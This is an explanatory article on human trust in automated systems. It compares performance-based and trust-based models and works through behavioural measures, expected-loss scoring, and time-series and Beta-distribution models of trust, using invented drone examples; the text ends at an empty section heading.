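# Performance-based and trust-based models of human trust in automated systems, and how each is measured

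## What it means to trust an automated worker

Trust in automation, a research topic in human factors and robotics, is the attitude people hold toward machines that act on their behalf, such as autopilots, industrial controllers and mobile robots. Researchers began studying how this attitude affects people's use of such machines because people often use them badly, for example by leaving a failing autopilot in charge or refusing a controller that would have helped. A model of trust estimates, usually in numbers, how much a given person trusts a given machine at a given time, and what follows from that trust. Models fall into two broad families. Performance-based models infer trust from results, meaning the machine's successes and failures, the person's takeovers, or the score the two achieve together. Trust-based models treat trust as a separate state of the person that nobody can observe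 directly, and use it to explain or predict what the person does and how well the team performs.

Suppose a person on the ground supervises a small drone as it follows a coastline, and can take the controls at any time. Software separates water from land in images from a downward-facing camera and steers along the line between them. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016), a doctoral thesis from McGill University, describes a similar real flight in Barbados. A foam aircraft with a one-metre wingspan followed a kilometre of shoreline by itself, 150 metres up and in a crosswind. Near the end, the software labelled a large shallow reef as land, and the aircraft headed out to sea. The operator could not briefly correct the course and then return control to the software, and could only disengage it and order the aircraft home. Xu suspected afterwards that a brief manual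 override might have rescued the flight, and designed the later systems to allow one.

### The supervisor-worker loop

Xu calls the resulting arrangement a supervisor-worker team. The software (the "agent") receives camera images and sends steering commands to the actuator, the low-level controller that moves the vehicle. As the vehicle turns, the view changes and the agent computes the next command. The supervisor watches and may also send steering commands. Both sets of commands go through a switch before they reach the actuator, and whenever the supervisor sends a command, the switch lets it through and blocks the agent's. The vehicle carries out the supervisor's command without checking whether it is sensible or safe.

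A command of this kind is an intervention. Xu counts only direct control inputs, such as a push on the stick or a turn of the wheel, and leaves out new waypoints and new missions. This restriction is useful because a computer can estimate trust from moment to moment using a continuous stream of steering corrections, but hardly from an occasional change of destination. People may intervene because the agent is doing its job poorly, or because it has met conditions beyond its programming, as when a drone makes no headway against a strong wind and the supervisor weaves it toward the target by hand. The supervisor may also just want the agent to go somewhere else, which is no criticism of it.

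In this loop, Xu assumes that the supervisor and agent pursue the same goals, that the supervisor pays attention throughout, and that the agent trusts the supervisor completely, so Xu needs to study only the supervisor's trust in the agent. Real supervisors do not always pay attention, but the assumption of shared goals matters more because it presupposes an answer to a question researchers dispute, which is whether a supervisor's view of the machine's aims affects trust.

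### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Many studies of robots take their definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of earlier research on automation. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter because a supervisor would not need to trust a drone if they could predict exactly where it would fly, or if they had nothing at stake because they didn't care about the aircraft or its pictures.

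Lee and See call trust an attitude because they use a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The supervisor believes that the drone has coped well with sand and forest, feels that it will cope with the next stretch, intends to leave it alone, and keeps both hands off the controls. Trust is the second step and reliance is the last. The later steps also depend on workload, awareness of the situation, confidence in one's own flying, and the effort of switching the automation on or off, so a supervisor with a second job to do may leave the drone in charge while trusting it very little, and a skilled pilot may fly by hand despite trusting it a good deal.

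Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, had drawn a similar distinction for people at work. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that person, and they separate the willingness to take a risk from taking it. In their example, an employee cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. To an onlooker, this looks the same as trust. The drone's override offers similar protection. A supervisor who can take the controls within a second risks little by leaving the agent alone over an easy beach, so not intervening there is weak evidence of trust. Mayer and colleagues also require that the trusting person perceive the other party as acting with volition, and it is doubtful that a coastline tracker qualifies. Lee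 and See's definition has no such condition, which is one reason it suits machines better.

Xu distinguishes the *degree of trust*, an assessment of the trusted party that Xu represents as a number between 0 and 1, from the *act of trust*, the decision to rely on that party and the behaviour that follows. Both can relate to a particular goal. For example, someone who trusts a robot to vacuum the floor would probably not trust it to greet guests. Anyone can log the act, but only the supervisor has access to the degree, and even a sincere report of it contains bias and noise.

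Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the machine, the degree to which it deserves trust. Two supervisors may watch the same flight and form different opinions of the drone. Xu argues that removing whatever varies from person to person arguably leaves an objective assessment of trustworthiness, and places several published models of "trust" in this class. A formula that uses only the drone's successes and failures gives the same number for every supervisor. It therefore estimates the drone's trustworthiness, and it estimates trust only to the extent that supervisors respond to the same record in the same way.

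Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also define *resolution*, which is how sharply a person's trust separates different levels of capability, and *specificity*, which is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A supervisor who holds the same moderate trust along the whole coast could be right on average but too suspicious over the beach and too relaxed over the reef. The Barbados team did better by adjusting its trust along the way. Earlier tests on recorded footage had shown that reefs were difficult (five volunteers who marked the coastline by hand disagreed strongly there), so the team grew very cautious while the drone crossed a large reef patch and regained confidence afterward.

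Poor calibration can lead to two kinds of harm, misuse and disuse, terms that Lee and See take from Parasuraman and Riley. *Misuse* is inappropriate reliance, in which people unwittingly violate the assumptions on which the automation depends. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Disuse* is the rejection of capable automation, as when operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers. Misuse and disuse are behaviors that may or may not result from the attitudes of overtrust and distrust. The overworked supervisor who leaves a distrusted drone to cross the reef alone, for instance, is misusing it without overtrusting it.

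### What trust rests on

A person can have different grounds for trusting the same machine. Lee and See sort them under three headings:

- **Performance** is what the automation does, now and in the past, including its reliability and its ability. For the drone, this is its record of staying on the coastline.
- **Process** is how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. The Barbados software looked for blue water. A supervisor who knew this could have expected trouble over a pale reef before seeing a single failure.
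- **Purpose** is why someone built the automation, and whether people are using it as its designers intended. It also covers the impression that the machine is on the user's side.

Lee and See match these grounds to the three factors Mayer and colleagues identified in trust between people. Performance corresponds to *ability*, the skills a person brings to the task. Process corresponds to *integrity*, which means keeping to principles that the other party finds acceptable. Purpose corresponds to *benevolence*, which means having motives that align with the other party's. The first pairing is easier to accept than the other two, because an algorithm does not keep to principles the way a colleague does, and any benevolence behind a drone is more naturally attributed to its designer.

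Predictability is different from trust, though the two are easy to confuse. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. The boss is predictable, but nobody will risk bringing bad news. Similarly, if a drone veered out to sea at every reef, its predictability would help its supervisor know exactly when to take over, but the supervisor would not trust it over reefs.

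Xu reduces the list to two kinds of trust: *performance-centric* trust, which rests on competence and reliability, and *intention-centric* trust, which rests on the other party's aims and whether it means well. A passenger in a self-driving car may be satisfied with its driving and still wonder whether the controller will put the passenger's safety first. Xu grants that such worries carry over to human-robot teams but leaves them out of the thesis, arguing that performance is easier to model mathematically. Participants in Xu's experiments were explicitly assured that the robots were built only to do their tasks and were in no way adversarial. This is a reasonable way to isolate performance, but it means the experiments cannot be used to measure how much intentions matter.

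In comparing earlier schemes, Xu's thesis oddly puts Lee and See's "process" on the intention-centric side, together with purpose. Knowing that the software searches for blue water helps the supervisor predict where it will fail, but it isn't evidence that the software has good intentions. A two-way split tends to treat understanding a machine as part of believing in its good intentions, although the two are different.

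### Three meanings of "performance-based"

Researchers use the phrase "performance-based trust" for at least three ideas.

In one usage, performance causes trust. Trust rises when the drone tracks the shore well and falls when it turns out to sea. A model of this kind calculates trust from the machine's record. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004), in *Trust Dynamics*, object that an outcome affects trust only through the trusting party's interpretation of it. A supervisor who blames the drone's turn out to sea on an unusual reef will probably lose less trust in the drone than one who blames the same turn on bad software.

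In another usage, performance is the evidence from which an observer infers trust, such as the supervisor's interventions or the team's results. Mayer and colleagues' example of the distrusted colleague shows how this inference can go wrong. Rezaei Khavas (2021) makes a similar point about robots in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, noting that researchers who measure trust through behaviour must decide which behaviours count as trust and then show that those behaviours reflect the person's attitude.

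Trust can also be about performance. The same review reports a distinction between performance-based trust, which concerns a robot's reliability and competence at a task, and relation-based trust, which concerns its acceptance as a sincere and ethical social agent. This distinction is close to Xu's, and it does not specify where the trust came from or how to measure it.

What causes trust can differ from what the trust is about. Suppose the drone keeps drifting over the reef, and its supervisor begins to suspect that the manufacturer programmed it to collect reef images for another customer. The drone's performance has made the supervisor lose trust in the manufacturer's intentions. Or suppose a colleague recommends the drone, and the supervisor trusts it to fly well without having seen it fly. This trust is about performance, but it comes from the recommendation rather than from any performance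 the supervisor has witnessed. Evidence that failures lower trust therefore does not show that interventions measure trust or that supervisors care only about competence.

The survey *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) divides the models another way, into those that compute trust from performance and those that compute the performance of the collaboration from trust. Most models of the first kind feed the result back to the robot, which adjusts its behaviour to what the human expects. One of them identifies unreliable robots in a group and gives them less critical tasks, so its result seems closer to an estimate of trustworthiness than to a measure of anyone's attitude. Models of the second kind are used to change the robot's trust-related behaviour and, through it, the whole team's results.

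According to the survey, computing trust from performance is popular because studies often find a high correlation between the two. That correlation doesn't show whether performance affects trust or trust affects performance. The two classes of model also use "performance" differently. In models that calculate trust, it mostly means the robot's performance, while in models that start from trust, it means the team's. These can differ, since a team may score well when its supervisor distrusts a poor drone and corrects it skilfully. Some models cover both directions. One in the survey sets an initial level of trust from the operator's experience, training and view of the system, updates it using system performance, workload and the number of switches from manual to autonomous control, and then calculates how the change in trust affects the team's performance.

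Performance-based models treat performance as a cause of trust when they calculate trust from the machine's record, and as a sign of trust when they infer it from interventions or scores. Trust-based models usually include the machine's record as one of several causes. They treat interventions and questionnaire answers as imperfect evidence of a hidden state of trust, which helps to produce team performance. Both approaches are compatible with different views of what trust is about. Xu's model, OPTIMo, is trust-based because it estimates a hidden trust state, although the trust it estimates is purely performance-centric.

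The two directions of calculation are compatible, since a drone's flying can alter its supervisor's trust and that trust can alter what the supervisor does next. The two positions differ on whether a model needs to include trust as the intermediate step. If trust were a fixed function of the drone's record, the record alone would be enough to predict the next intervention, and dropping trust from the model would not make the prediction worse. A trust-based model therefore justifies its added complexity only if the supervisor's state provides information that the record lacks.

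## Reading trust from interventions and task results

A researcher who doubts that a hidden state of trust is worth modelling can record what supervisors do and take that as the measure of their trust. The supervisor's commands already pass through a switch on their way to the drone, so a computer can record them with their times for the whole flight without the supervisor having to look away from the coastline. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021), a review of the methods researchers use, points out that people usually have to pause the task to answer a questionnaire, which can change the task and make them perform worse. The review cites an experiment in which repeatedly filling in a six-item workload questionnaire raised people's workload by 18%. Asking only at the end avoids the pause but relies on memory.

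Behaviour can also have consequences that an answer on a form does not. A supervisor who leaves the drone alone over a reef, for example, may lose it. Some researchers build such stakes into their experiments. In an investment game that Kohn and colleagues describe, a participant receives some money and may send part of it to a partner, knowing that the amount sent might triple. The partner can be a machine, and the amount sent is the measure of trust.

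The best argument for behavioural measures is that misuse and disuse are themselves behaviours. A drone operator's employer who wants to avoid another loss over a reef needs to know whether supervisors take over there. Their attitude matters to the employer mainly because it might help predict takeovers, which the log already records. Using the log to measure the attitude itself is harder, because reliance doesn't depend on trust alone.

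### Six measures from one flight

Suppose the coastline drone flies for ten minutes. Wherever the shore forks, at a lagoon or a river mouth, the software proposes a branch and the supervisor accepts or rejects it. The supervisor can also press a key to compare the software's map of land and water with the raw camera picture. Here is a made-up log of the flight.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:04 | The software starts to drift out to sea over a reef |
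| 2:10–2:40 | The supervisor steers |
| 5:00–5:15 | The supervisor steers along an easy beach, although the software was on course |
| 7:18 | The software starts to drift over a sandbar |
| 7:30–8:45 | The supervisor steers |
| 9:20–9:28 | The software drifts and recovers by itself, and the supervisor does nothing |
| Whole flight | 12 checks of the camera picture, all under automatic control; 10 proposals, of which the supervisor accepts 7; shoreline in view for 540 of 600 seconds |

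The supervisor steers for two minutes in total, which leaves eight minutes of automatic control. The usual behavioural measures then come out like this:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Usual sign of more trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Interventions ÷ minutes under automatic control | 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375 per minute | Lower |
| Share of time under automatic control | Automatic time ÷ total time | 480 ÷ 600 = 80% | Higher |
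| Takeover delay | Average time from the start of a fault to the supervisor's first command | (6 + 12) ÷ 2 = 9 seconds | Longer |
| Checking frequency | Checks ÷ minutes under automatic control | 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 per minute | Lower |
| Acceptance rate | Proposals accepted ÷ proposals made | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% | Higher |
| Team score | Depends on the task; here, time with the shoreline in view ÷ total time | 540 ÷ 600 = 90% | Higher |

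Each of these involves choices that can change the result. A supervisor can only take over while the software is flying, so dividing interventions by the whole ten minutes, which would give 0.3 per minute, understates the rate. The difference is large for people who keep the controls after taking over. Someone who took over after one minute and flew by hand for the other nine would score 0.1 per minute over the whole flight, and so appear more trusting than the supervisor in the log, but would score 1 per minute over the single minute of automatic control.

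The share of time under automatic control would be 10% for this person, which would show how little they rely on the automation. But this measure averages over time, so it can hide changes. In the log, the share falls from 90% in the first five minutes to 70% in the last five, while the overall figure is 80%. Kohn and colleagues observe that researchers often average behaviour over blocks of time because the statistics are easier, and so lose some of the fine timing that made a continuous record attractive.

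Takeover delay is harder to interpret. In theory, a person who relies heavily on the machine isn't ready to step in, so a slow reaction suggests high trust, but Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence for this. Researchers also measure how long people take to decide whether to accept a machine's recommendation, and they treat slowness there as a sign of doubt. A twelve-second delay can therefore count as evidence of trust or distrust, depending on what the supervisor was responding to. The supervisor never reacted to the drift at 9:20, so the mean delay of nine seconds leaves out what may be the clearest sign of inattention in the flight. It helps to report with the mean that the supervisor responded to two of the three faults.

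How often people check depends on how much time or effort a check takes. Kohn and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants lost 30 seconds for each check. A supervisor who only has to press a key will probably check more often than one who loses half a minute, even if both trust the software equally. When supervisors check by looking, an eye tracker can count their glances at the machine's part of the display.

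The acceptance rate combines cases where the supervisor already agreed with the software and cases where the supervisor deferred to it. Suppose the supervisor had privately chosen a branch before seeing each proposal. On six occasions the software proposed the same branch, so accepting it took no trust. On the other four they disagreed, and the supervisor accepted the software's choice once. Some researchers count only these disagreements, which would lower the rate from 70% to 25%.

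A team score is the least direct of the six. Kohn and colleagues accept it as a stand-in for trust only when the automation is always right and any errors must come from people who didn't follow it. The drone doesn't meet these conditions, because it makes mistakes and a skilled supervisor can make up for them. Kohn and colleagues also say in the same review that researchers generally don't use outcomes as a proxy for trust, so their position is not entirely settled.

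### Scoring appropriate reliance

None of the measures so far shows whether the supervisor was right to accept or refuse. To find out, a researcher sorts each decision by whether the machine's output was correct. In the invented flight, seven of the ten proposals were correct and three were wrong.

| | Proposal correct | Proposal wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor accepts** | Appropriate reliance: 6 | Over-reliance: 1 |
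| **Supervisor rejects** | Under-reliance: 1 | Appropriate rejection: 2 |

The supervisor made the appropriate decision in eight of ten cases, for a score of 80%. A second supervisor who accepted four correct proposals and all three wrong ones would also have an acceptance rate of 70%, but would score only 40%.

One overall score isn't enough, though, because a supervisor who accepted everything without looking would get 70%, the share of proposals the software gets right. Two separate error rates are more informative. The supervisor in the log accepted one of three wrong proposals (33% over-reliance) and rejected one of seven correct ones (14% under-reliance). The supervisor who accepts everything has 100% over-reliance and no under-reliance.

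*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust. In 18 of them, researchers scored reliance against some ideal. In one of these, by Jensen and colleagues, participants searched a set of images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images it made sense to delegate, given the aid's reliability. In the survey's illustration, delegating 18 images would be too many and 10 too few.

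Researchers more often compared how people rated a reliable machine and an unreliable one, and called trust calibrated if the reliable machine got the higher rating. As Wischnewski and colleagues point out, this is only a relative test. People may tell the two machines apart and still trust both too much. Scoring decisions against the correct answer avoids this problem.

But using the table requires knowing the correct answer. An experimenter knows it, while on a real flight it may become known only much later, or never. The table also classifies decisions by their outcomes, which can be unfair. If a proposal had a 95% chance of being correct but turned out to be wrong, accepting it counts as over-reliance, even though almost any sensible supervisor would have accepted it. It would be fairer to judge the decision by the risk at the time.

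### Scoring overrides against expected loss

*Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation* (Freedy, De Visser and colleagues, 2007) proposed a score of this kind for people who supervise armed ground robots. In each mission of a military simulation, the operator had to get an unmanned vehicle to a checkpoint, where it would pick out and shoot six attackers by itself. The operator watched for failures and could select a target by hand, turn the vehicle to face an enemy, or drive it closer so that it missed less often. The instructions were to override the vehicle only when this would shorten the mission, which removed some other motives for taking control.

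Twelve people aged 18 to 25 took part, most with several years of gaming experience. After about an hour and a half of training, each completed fifteen missions, five at each of three levels of firing competence, and rated their trust after every mission. The behavioural measure of trust was the distance the operator drove the vehicle under manual control.

Operators who started with the least competent vehicle drove the better ones by hand more than those who started with the most competent vehicle. Two people supervising equally good machines could therefore intervene different amounts because of their earlier experience. A formula that used only the current vehicle's record would miss this effect, though one that covered the whole session might not. The finding is statistically significant but fragile, since twelve people spread evenly over six possible orders leaves only two per order.

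The ratings are more puzzling because average trust in the least competent vehicle rose from 58 to 78 over five missions, although the vehicle got no better. Ratings of the other two stayed at about 85 and 90. Freedy and colleagues suggest that once operators know a vehicle will make mistakes, they trust it to make them. Mayer and colleagues would probably call this predictability rather than trust. Alternatively, the operators may have been partly rating how well they could manage the vehicle.

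Mission times with the poor vehicle fell over the same five missions. The researchers attribute this to operators learning to override it and drive it closer to its targets. If they are right, this behaviour helped improve both the team's results and the operators' stated trust, which would suggest that trust was rising. The distance measure counts the same behaviour as distrust, so it would suggest that trust was falling.

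For their score, the researchers started from the idea that a rational operator takes over when leaving the robot in charge is likely to be costly. They define a relative expected loss:

REL = (P₁C₁ + P₂C₂ + … + PₙCₙ) ÷ K

Here n is the number of trials and K is the number of times the operator overrode the robot. Each product PᵢCᵢ is the expected loss from leaving the robot in control during trial i, which seems to mean the probability of a failure times its cost. *Measurement of trust in human-robot collaboration* (2007), by the same team, also presents this approach and calls it a decision-analytical measure of trust.

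Suppose the drone's route has a total expected loss of 40 points. A supervisor who overrides four times scores 10. One who overrides once scores 40, which suggests overtrust because the supervisor let so much risk pass without intervening. One who overrides twenty times scores 2, which suggests undertrust. A supervisor who never intervenes gets no score because K is zero, even though on a dangerous route this would be the clearest case of over-reliance. The score also ignores where the overrides happened, so four along the beach count the same as four over the reef.

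Freedy and colleagues avoided the second problem by plotting individual trials, with expected loss on one axis and overrides on the other. They tried this on a single operator under a wide range of conditions and did no statistical analysis. The points fell into three clusters, which they labelled over-trust (high expected loss, few overrides), under-trust (low expected loss, many overrides) and proper trust, where overrides rose and fell with expected loss. They proposed using the region of an expert operator's results as the standard and training other operators according to how far their results were from it.

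The clusters are harder to interpret because, according to the paper, the expected losses on the plot come from the formula above, which already divides by the number of overrides. If so, overrides affect both axes, and trials with few overrides would tend to move toward the over-trust corner for purely arithmetical reasons. Judging overrides by the risk at the time is still a good idea, but the resulting score is closer to a measure of calibration than of trust, since an operator whose attitude never changed would get a different score with a better robot.

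### How common these measures are

Rezaei Khavas and colleagues found that many models of human-robot trust use the performance of the collaboration as a main input, usually combined with something else. Xu's OPTIMo adds the robot's failures and the supervisor's interventions. Another model combines the robot's speed with the person's muscle fatigue, workload and expectations. There are exceptions, such as a model for emergency evacuation that starts from the danger a person perceives and from how the robot looks and behaves. A model's inputs are not necessarily how researchers measure trust when they evaluate a machine. A model can take interventions as an input and still be checked against what people report, so these models don't show that most evaluations infer trust from interventions and task results.

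According to Kohn and colleagues, self-report is the most common kind of measure in the wider literature on trust in automation, and the most common self-report measure is a scale the researchers made up themselves, often with a single question. Their earlier survey found that 31% of the measures reviewed were custom rating scales. The most popular published questionnaire is a twelve-item checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). *Positive bias in the trust in automated systems survey* (Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2019) found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which reviews how researchers use and alter this questionnaire, describes subjective measurement as still widespread.

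Kohn and colleagues also criticize a great many researchers for using one measure of trust, "often behavioral", and claiming without enough evidence that it captures trust. So behavioural measures are hardly rare. The review left "robot" out of its search terms to keep the number of results manageable. It included some robot studies found through reference lists and experts' suggestions, but its ranking can't show which measures are usual in robotics.

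Two surveys of narrower fields found a greater mix of measures. In the 96 calibration papers that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, researchers most often combined ratings with behaviour. Sixteen papers used the Jian questionnaire, compared with the 18 that scored reliance against an ideal. Calibration research may measure behaviour more often than other trust research does because it studies whether people use machines appropriately. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers in which a person makes the final decision with a machine's help. They found that designs and measures varied so much that results could be hard to replicate.

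The premise that most evaluations infer trust from interventions and results is therefore wrong for research on trust in automation as a whole. It is more plausible for robots under human supervision, where control inputs are already available to record, but the figures above don't establish it.

The surveys also weaken the argument that behaviour has consequences. Vereschak and colleagues found that experiments often failed to include the main elements of trust, such as vulnerability. Wischnewski and colleagues' sample had 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies. Some of these studies paid participants for doing well, which gave them something to lose, but losing a bonus is much less serious than losing an aircraft. The argument is stronger for logs from machines in everyday use, where a mistake can cause real damage.

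## Calculating trust from the machine's successes and failures

Other researchers use models that estimate a supervisor's trust from how well the machine has worked so far, rather than from logs of the supervisor's interventions. If the coastline drone has followed nine stretches of beach and strayed off course over one reef, such a model calculates a trust score from those ten results and updates it after the eleventh.

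With this approach, a computer can record a machine's results without interrupting anyone, as long as it is clear what counts as success. Performance also seems to matter a great deal to trust. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) calls it the dominant influence on trust in robots, citing a meta-analysis among other work, and bases its model on performance for that reason. Engineers can also improve performance, for example by making the drone's software work better over reefs, but they can't do much about a supervisor's temperament.

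Designers can use such a model before they build anything. *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) explains that a model with the right starting values can generate trust, reliance and results for a whole mission, which makes it easy to compare two designs. The paper takes a performance-centric view and assumes that the machine does not deceive anyone and has not been tampered with.

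Such predictions still need to be tested on people. Hussein and colleagues describe a model by Clare in which trust depends on the gap between expected and observed performance. The model predicted that operators of several unmanned vehicles would do better if they started with less trust, because they would intervene more. In the experiment, lowering initial trust made no difference to performance overall, and the operators whose trust was lowered made more errors. Only frequent video-game players benefited, perhaps because they had attention to spare for the extra interventions.

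### The pasteurisation plant

Many later models build on a 1992 study by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial.

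Yang and colleagues report pump faults on trials 26 and 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) adds that the pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and fell sharply after the faults. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), used the same kind of plant and found that the effect of a fault lasted for several trials.

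Lee and Moray captured this with a time-series equation, which predicts each rating partly from the one before:

Trust(t) = φ₁Trust(t−1) + A₁Performance(t) + A₁φ₂Performance(t−1) + A₂Fault(t) + A₂φ₃Fault(t−1) + a(t)

The terms have these meanings:

- Trust(t) is the rating after trial t, and Trust(t−1) is the rating after the previous trial. φ₁ is the share of the old rating that carries over.
- Performance(t) is the plant's output on trial t, and A₁ is how far one unit of output moves trust.
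- A₁φ₂Performance(t−1) is any further effect of the previous trial's output, beyond what the previous rating already reflects.
- Fault(t) marks whether a pump fault occurred on trial t. A₂ is its immediate effect, which should be negative.
- A₂φ₃Fault(t−1) is any further effect of a fault on the previous trial.
- a(t) is the random remainder.

For example, with invented values of 0.6 for φ₁, −2 for A₂ and −0.2 for φ₃, a fault that lasts one trial lowers trust by 2 points. On the next trial, 1.2 points of that loss carry over, but the term for the previous trial's fault adds back 0.4, leaving a loss of 0.8. The loss then shrinks by 40% on each trial, to 0.48 and then 0.29. A model that used only the current trial would predict a full recovery as soon as the pump worked again.

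In Lee's thesis, a related equation that combined ratings of trust, ratings of self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how people used the three automatic controllers. Trust is an input to this equation, so these figures do not measure how much of the variation in trust the plant's record explains.

According to Dekarske and colleagues, the instructions presented trust as one of four criteria for assessing the plant's performance, along with its predictability, its dependability and participants' faith in it. They suggest that this wording may have led participants to tie their trust to performance and ignore outside causes. If so, some of the close link between performance and trust in the ratings came from the wording of the instructions.

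### How much more failures count

Lee and Moray's participants saw very few faults. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether failures still affect trust more than successes do when failures are common, so they gave 75 people an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants studied 150 pictures and then, on each of 40 trials, picked which of two pictures they had seen before. The aid then gave its advice, and they could change their answer. After learning whether their final answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

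| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as right advice did. Yang and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more than successes do, even when the aid is wrong 30% of the time. Earlier experiments, including Lee and Moray's, also suggest that failures have the greater effect.

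It's less clear that people give a machine's failures extra weight, because failures of a mostly reliable machine are also more surprising. If someone kept a running average of how often an aid was right, and it was right 80% of the time, an error would move that average about four times as far as a correct answer, even though the person gave both equal weight. For an aid that is right 70% of the time, the ratio would be a little over two. A ratio of about three is therefore weak evidence of a bias. But if surprise were the whole explanation, the changes in trust should have depended on the aid's reliability, and Yang and colleagues found no significant sign that they did.

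The table also shows why the machine's record may not be enough to calculate trust. When the aid was wrong, trust in it fell by 5.0 points among people who abandoned a correct answer to follow it, and by 3.7 points among those who kept their correct answer. When the aid was right, trust rose more among people who had first answered wrongly than among those who already had the right answer. Both differences were statistically significant. A formula based only on the aid's successes and failures could not account for either one.

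Trust also varied widely between people. After 40 trials with the 70% reliable aid, it averaged 56.6, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. Participants who had scored higher on an earlier questionnaire about their willingness to trust machines in general tended to trust the aid more at the end. At the same level of reliability, ten extra points on the questionnaire were associated with about 4.5 extra points of trust.

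### Trust as a running count

Trust eventually levels off, which fixed gains and losses can't reproduce. If each success added 1.6 points and each failure took away 4.3, trust in the 90% reliable aid would rise by about ten points every ten trials until it passed the top of the scale. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) built a model in which trust does level off. It represents trust at any moment with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape. A larger α moves the curve toward 1, a larger β moves it toward 0, and the curve narrows as their total grows.

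Each result changes one of the two numbers:

- After a success, α increases by wˢ and β stays the same.
- After a failure, β increases by wᶠ and α stays the same.

The predicted trust is the average of the curve, α ÷ (α + β). Each supervisor has four personal values: the starting α, the starting β, and the weights wˢ and wᶠ. With these values, the model predicts how much a particular supervisor trusts the drone, not just how trustworthy the drone is.

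Here are five made-up results for the coastline drone. Its supervisor starts with α = 6 and β = 4 and has weights wˢ = 1 and wᶠ = 3.

| Step | Result | α | β | Predicted trust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 6 | 4 | 0.600 | |
| 1 | Success | 7 | 4 | 0.636 | +0.036 |
| 2 | Success | 8 | 4 | 0.667 | +0.030 |
| 3 | Failure | 8 | 7 | 0.533 | −0.133 |
| 4 | Success | 9 | 7 | 0.563 | +0.029 |
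| 5 | Success | 10 | 7 | 0.588 | +0.026 |

Trust persists because each new result is added to the totals of earlier ones. The failure has three times the weight of a success, so four successes and one failure leave the supervisor slightly less trusting than at the start. Trust stabilises because each new result is a smaller part of a growing total. After 80 successes and 20 failures, this supervisor's predicted trust would be 0.573, and one more failure would lower it only to 0.562.

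Stabilisation makes predicted trust slow to fall when a machine becomes less reliable. If the drone's software then broke and the drone failed on five of its next ten tasks, predicted trust would still be about 0.54. A real supervisor might stop trusting it much sooner. Lee and Moray's participants lost a lot of trust at trial 40, even after many good trials.

The rule also gives the same result regardless of the order of successes and failures. The supervisor in the example ends at 0.588 whether the drone fails on its first task or its fifth. Dekarske and colleagues found signs that order does matter. In their online experiment, 80 people searched a grid for odd circles alongside automated searchers that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the ones they passed. For the group whose searchers changed in capability from trial to trial, a model with a memory of earlier trials predicted trust better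 than an ordinary regression. An earlier analysis by two of the researchers also found that people gave higher ratings to searchers whose movements were easier to follow, a factor that a list of successes and failures doesn't include.

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who supervised four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. They fitted the model to each person's earlier trust ratings, then predicted the later ones. The average error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a time-series model of Lee and Moray's type. Their model was also more accurate than Xu's OPTIMo, which can use data on interventions too. Guo and Yang attribute part of the advantage to stabilisation. The two older models change trust by a linear rule, and the researchers had to cut off any prediction that fell outside the scale.

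A model's average error can hide the people it describes badly. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types. *Bayesian decision makers* adjusted their trust much as the model predicts, *oscillators* had trust that swung up and down, and *disbelievers* kept their trust low throughout. The model can represent a disbeliever with a low starting α and a small wˢ. It represents an oscillator less well, because the model's changes in trust keep getting smaller and the oscillator's do not.

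### Updating trust during a task

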